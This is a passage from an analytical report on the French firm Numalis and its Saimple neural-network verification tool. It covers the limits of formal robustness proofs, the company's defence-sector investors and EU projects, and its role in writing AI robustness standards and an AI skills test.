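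A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen input. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues acknowledge in *MLEAP Final report* that most properties current tools can verify are local. The exceptions involve networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The MLEAP team used the academic tool Nnenum to check ten safety properties across whole ranges of flight conditions, proving seven and finding counterexamples to the other three. These properties specify which instructions the network may give in a stated situation, so they are closer to correctness than robustness is.

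Such a rule is much harder to write for a camera image, because nobody can define a dent or a pedestrian as a range of pixel values. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* treats specifying what a network should do as a research topic in its own right.

### Does formal analysis work on large networks?

The usual objection to tools like Saimple is that they can't handle large networks. A year before the MLEAP report, EASA and Collins Aerospace reached a similar conclusion in a project called ForMuLA. They applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. The methods could help check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs.

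The MLEAP tests support the objection, but they also show that the number of parameters isn't the only factor. The crater network was small, and its proofs still collapsed when all the pixels could vary by ±2. They held up much better when only a streak could vary, even by the full range from black to white. Saimple could process YOLOv5 because the disturbance was local and tiny.

Recent research has made progress on narrow problems. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case*, used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check networks that detect faults in satellites. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under three-dimensional disturbances. A homography describes how a flat surface, such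 as a runway, changes shape in an image when the camera moves. A few numbers describe the movement, so the analyser doesn't have to let thousands of pixels vary independently. The method was up to 89% faster than the previous best and gave bounds up to 7% tighter.

Segmentation, the subject of FM-VNN, is still difficult. ANITI (2026) describes existing methods that run a network many times on noisy copies of an image to give a statistical guarantee for each pixel, and judges them too slow for real use. Its researchers propose starting from a limit on how fast the network's output can change. They then model an attacker with a fixed budget, where changing a pixel's label uses up part of the budget and does some damage. Calculating the most damage possible within that budget gives a guarantee for the whole image.

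This work is far from covering large language models. The MLEAP report says that most tools can't easily process them, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what local robustness means for text. Changing a pixel by one level barely alters a picture, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Numalis tried Saimple on a speech-recognition network, which the report calls a world first. But the formal analysis covered only a handful of recordings, and the hardware gave out before the team found the noise level at which the transcript changed.

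### Back to computer arithmetic

In 2023 Numalis returned to its original speciality with RAHW ("Robust AI on Hardware"), a two-year project with the University of Perpignan and the company Secapem, funded by the Occitanie region. The partners wanted to move neural networks from desktop computers to small specialised chips that use fixed-point arithmetic, the type behind the Patriot failure. Shorter numbers suit these chips, but they add rounding errors to any noise already in the input.

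The small network above shows how the two problems interact. Suppose a chip rounds each input down to a multiple of 0.25. It can store 1 and 0.5 exactly, but the slightest downward noise turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. The lowest score for A is then 2 × (0.75 + 0.25) = 2. With separate intervals for h₁ and h₂, the highest score for B is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. These ranges overlap, so the guarantee that previously held for noise up to 0.125 no longer holds for any noise. A still wins because x₂ stays positive, but proving it takes an analyser that tracks how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Numalis hasn't reported how much robustness real networks lost on the RAHW hardware.

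## Investors, public contracts and growth since 2020

Numalis doesn't publish its sales of Saimple. The money on public record since 2020 comes from investors who bought shares and sponsors who paid for its projects. Several organisations have done both. The missile maker MBDA, for example, took part in CALVINN, became a shareholder in early 2020, and later that year set a challenge that Numalis won.

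### MBDA's stake in 2020

MBDA, jointly owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, announced in February 2020 that it was buying a stake in Numalis. MBDA's chief executive, Éric Béranger, expected the investment to give the company the "essential building blocks" for validating, and eventually certifying, the AI in its missile systems (Valpolini, 2020, *Numalis and MBDA join forces to build tomorrow's explainable AI systems*).

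MBDA became a minority shareholder in Numalis alongside some business angels, private individuals who invest in young companies. MBDA had already supported a Numalis pilot site for a few years, according to Numalis. Neither company seems to have published the price or size of the stake.

The trade press confirmed the deal, though Shephard Media's *MBDA looks to grow AI technology validation* mostly repeats the announcement. Osborne's *MBDA Takes Stake In French AI Validation Specialist* also mentions Numalis's ability to confirm numerical accuracy, so the company's older work on rounding errors may still have been part of its appeal to MBDA.

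### The €5 million round in 2023

In November 2023, Numalis (2023) announced that it had raised €5 million. The press release names four investors and quotes a reason for each:

- Definvest is a €100 million fund that the French defence ministry finances and the public investment bank Bpifrance manages. It buys stakes in small companies that matter to French defence. Alexandre Lahousse of the DGA said the agency was putting AI into some military equipment and needed ways to supervise and control the algorithms.
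- 115K, the venture capital fund of La Banque Postale, cited the quality of Numalis's work and its potential for assessing whether AI is explainable and reliable.
- MBDA wanted tools and expertise to guarantee that its algorithms are safe and explainable.
- Safran Corporate Ventures invests for the aerospace group Safran, which wanted to make AI easier to adopt under aviation's strict safety standards.

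The release doesn't give the company's valuation or say how much each investor paid. 115K normally makes first investments of €500,000 to €5 million, so it probably supplied at least a tenth of the total.

Numalis planned to spend the money on growth, faster expansion abroad, and research and development. Ioualalen said the company could now turn its technological leadership into commercial success, which suggests that sales had lagged behind the technology.

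These investors risked money, so their support is better evidence than the early prizes. But most of them had reasons to invest besides profit. MBDA and Safran both needed a way to validate their own AI, and a stake could help keep a useful supplier in business. Definvest exists to support French defence companies. None of the four investors published a test of Saimple to explain why it invested.

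Some investment databases leave out the 2020 deal. Fundable, for example, lists one round and a total of $5.3 million, roughly the dollar value of the 2023 round. In July 2026, VCBacked still gave November 2023 as the date of the latest funding. There is no public sign of a newer round or a change of ownership, but databases that omit the undisclosed 2020 investment could also have missed a later one.

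### Projects for MBDA, the railways and the space agency

Numalis (2020) announced in December 2020 that it had won VALERIA, the challenge MBDA had set in a Bpifrance competition. The work covered neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of program that learns a boundary between classes. MBDA wanted to understand how robust these algorithms are over their whole range of inputs, which is a more ambitious goal than measuring delta max. Numalis doesn't seem to have published the results. The win isn't independent proof that Saimple was better than its rivals, because MBDA already owned part of the company.

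Two customers in other industries had similar problems. For the French railway operator SNCF, Numalis analysed networks that detect trackside signs and could one day run on autonomous trains. The project, DetectAI, was also meant to help SNCF write a neural network validation method acceptable under railway standards. For the European Space Agency, Numalis worked on AITIVE with the University of London, the French aviation school ENAC and the company Spinworks. They studied how to verify an AI that guides and controls a spacecraft, partly by linking machine learning to control theory, the mathematics engineers already use for such systems. Numalis does not give the value of either contract.

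### European defence projects

Numalis has also joined at least four defence projects with European Union funding. The first two were AI4DEF, on using AI for situational awareness and planning, and JEY-CUAS, on defending against drones. The European Commission's *European Defence Industrial Development Programme 2020* (2021) lists a grant of €5.7 million towards AI4DEF's total cost of €7.1 million, and €13.5 million towards the €15.0 million cost of JEY-CUAS. (Numalis describes Airbus as the leader of AI4DEF, but Terma (2021), a Danish defence company, announced that it had won the project and would lead it.)

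The next project, CONVOY, aims to detect landmines and improvised bombs by combining drones, ground robots and eight types of sensor. The European Commission's *Result of the EDF 2022 Calls for Proposals* (2023) lists it among 41 projects, and defence-industry.eu's *European Defence Fund* gives its estimated budget as €4,986,989.50. The Spanish technology company GMV coordinates the project and lists Numalis as a partner. Numalis's job is to help design the AI, then assess and improve its reliability.

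GENIUS is a larger successor to CONVOY, also led by GMV. It began in December 2024 and will last 36 months, according to Numalis' *GENIUS Project launched to revolutionize threat detection and neutralization in modern warfare*. The Belgian Royal Military Academy's *GENIUS* puts its value at €25 million but does not specify whether this is the grant or the full cost. Numalis was still a partner in December 2025, according to a press release from Space Applications Services (2025).

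The Commission's published lists don't break the grants down by partner, so these totals are a poor guide to Numalis's income. Dividing each total equally among the partners gives a rough idea of Numalis's share.

| Project | Total | Partners | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4DEF | €5.7 million | 19 | €0.30 million |
| JEY-CUAS | €13.5 million | 38 | €0.36 million |
| CONVOY | €5.0 million | 10 | €0.50 million |
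| GENIUS | €25 million | 18 | €1.39 million |

The four shares add up to about €2.5 million, half the size of the 2023 investment but spread over about six years. Numalis's real share could be very different, since partners do different amounts of work. The Commission's figures for the programme that funded AI4DEF and JEY-CUAS allow a partial check. Small and medium-sized companies made up 35% of the programme's 420 participants and received 30% of its €158.3 million. The average was about €320,000 per company per project, close to the equal shares for those two projects.

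The projects also gave Numalis access to possible customers, such as Airbus and MBDA companies, which were partners in both AI4DEF and GENIUS. But the grants pay for research, and none of the projects requires a partner to buy Saimple.

### Staff and revenue

Numalis has more than tripled in size since around 2017, when it had seven people and was promoting Spoat and Wizoat. Numalis' *The no-guess company*, an undated slide presentation, gives the equivalent of 23 full-time staff, three-quarters of them engineers or PhDs. It mentions NoLeFa, a project that began at the end of 2024, so it probably dates from about then or later. Motherbase estimated that the company had 26 employees in January 2025 and 25 in April.

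Revenue and profit figures from Numalis's filed accounts don't seem to be public, possibly because French law allows small companies to keep their income statements confidential. ZoomInfo, a business database, puts the company's annual revenue below $5 million, which would fit almost any company of its size.

If each employee costs €80,000 a year, an assumed figure, 23 people cost €1.84 million a year. The €5 million from 2023 would cover that for about 2.7 years, or until the middle of 2026. Numalis was still trading and promoting its products in the summer of 2026, so it was probably covering a substantial part of its costs with money from customers and grants by then, unless it had raised money without announcing it. This calculation can't show how much came from customers and how much from grants.

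### Expansion abroad

In the 2023 press release, Ioualalen made France and the rest of Europe the priority for 2024 and said Numalis was also looking at North America and Asia. Numalis has made more progress in Europe, where it joined GENIUS with partners from six other EU countries and began working on European AI regulation. But these projects are mostly publicly funded and don't show that companies elsewhere in Europe are paying for Saimple.

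There is no comparable evidence from North America or Asia. In February 2025 Numalis demonstrated Saimple to ministerial delegations from 95 countries, but this was at a defence event in Paris during the international AI Action Summit, and it hasn't announced a foreign sale as a result. In June 2026 it attended the technology fair VivaTech, also in Paris. Business France, the agency that promotes French exports, listed Numalis at the agency's stand for one day. The rest of Numalis's schedule was at the stands of SNCF, La Banque Postale and the consultancy PwC.

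Numalis' home page, *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset*, displayed 12 names in August 2026. Four are the French defence ministry and agencies within it, and three are MBDA, Safran and La Banque Postale, so more than half the list is investors, their parent companies or the ministry behind Definvest. The other five are SNCF, PwC, the French nuclear safety authority, the European Space Agency and EASA. None of the 12 is North American or Asian. Numalis may have customers it can't name, but its visible business is still mainly French, with some work for European institutions.

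### Writing the standards

Numalis also helps write the rules that could create demand for its product. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which Saimple uses. Ioualalen edited the series, and Valpolini's 2020 article describes Numalis as leading the programme and MBDA as an active participant.

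The standards matter more because of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Numalis's slides set out how it expects this to work:

1. A CEN-CENELEC document called the AI Trustworthiness Framework tells developers what to do, such as defining the conditions in which a system will operate and the disturbances it may meet.
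2. The framework refers developers to ISO/IEC 24029 for ways to measure how stable the system is under those conditions.
3. Saimple makes the measurements, which go into an audit report.

If the final European standards follow this plan, many developers will need such measurements, and Numalis will have a tool ready. But the Act doesn't require formal methods, and developers can show that they comply without using the European standards. Numalis sometimes overstates the link. Its home page offers "the explainability reports required by Article 15", but that article covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and doesn't require explainability reports.

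A vendor that helps write a standard for its own market has a conflict of interest. It could favour the measurements its product already makes, or prepare for the new rules before its rivals see them. Numalis advertises part of this benefit, telling clients that they gain a "decisive advantage" from its membership of the standards bodies. Seeking such a benefit is not unusual. AFNOR, the French standards body, recruits companies to its committees by promising that they will influence future standards and become more competitive.

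ISO's rules limit one company's influence over a standard. An editor drafts the text and incorporates comments, but national standards bodies vote on it, with one vote each. An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The committee must also try to settle serious objections before the vote.

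These rules make it difficult for Numalis to force through a clause that others oppose, but they offer less protection against a bias that nobody notices. Few people outside the field know formal methods well, and many specialists build formal-methods tools themselves. The standard can also help competitors, since CEA could use it to promote PyRAT. There is no public evidence that Numalis misused its position. The larger risk is that users will treat compliance as proof that a system is safe, even though a stable answer can still be wrong.

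### Testing facilities and staff skills

The European Commission funds NoLeFa, a two-year pilot project meant to prepare for Union AI Testing Facilities, centres that would support enforcement of the AI Act. Numalis's partners in the project include the French computer science institute Inria and LNE, the laboratory that worked with it on FM-VNN and MLEAP. According to Numalis's slides, the project aims to produce a framework for notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to check products before sale. Numalis is therefore helping to design the testing system as well as the standards, while selling a tool that developers could use to prepare for the tests. The project should finish around the end of 2026, and its recommendations will show whether formal methods have a large role in official testing.

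The company has also started selling AICET, a test of what people know about AI. Numalis' *Launch of the AFNOR Spec for AICET* compares it to TOEIC, a widely used test of English for work. The test has three levels, from general understanding to expert, and covers theory, applications, practical deployment, law and ethics, and general knowledge. The University of Montpellier launched the project in early 2024 with Numalis, the local metropolitan authority and the company BionomeeX. The university credits the idea to Gabriel Krouk, a biologist at the French research agency CNRS, and says that engineering students and people changing careers have tried the test.

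AFNOR published the test's specification, AFNOR SPEC 2401, in October 2024. The university's headline overstates this by calling it AFNOR certification. A small group can write an AFNOR Spec without the broad agreement a full standard needs, and publication doesn't show that the test measures people's skills accurately. Numalis is again selling a product based on a document it helped to create, this time with fewer outside checks than at ISO.

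By June 2026 Numalis was marketing AICET, alongside Saimple, as a way for companies to "measure and certify" their employees' knowledge of AI. Its home page connects the test to Article 4 of the AI Act. The version of that article the EU adopted in 2024 required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough, but it didn't require a certificate. Numalis hasn't published the test's price or how many people have taken it.

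Numalis's home page now puts AI governance and staff skills ahead of validating models. The governance service helps companies organise their risk management and prepare documents for auditors under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. These services could reach far more customers than Saimple, because a bank that uses someone else's chatbot may need trained staff and proper records even if it never builds a neural network. But they depend much less on the mathematics that set Numalis apart, so the company will face more competitors.
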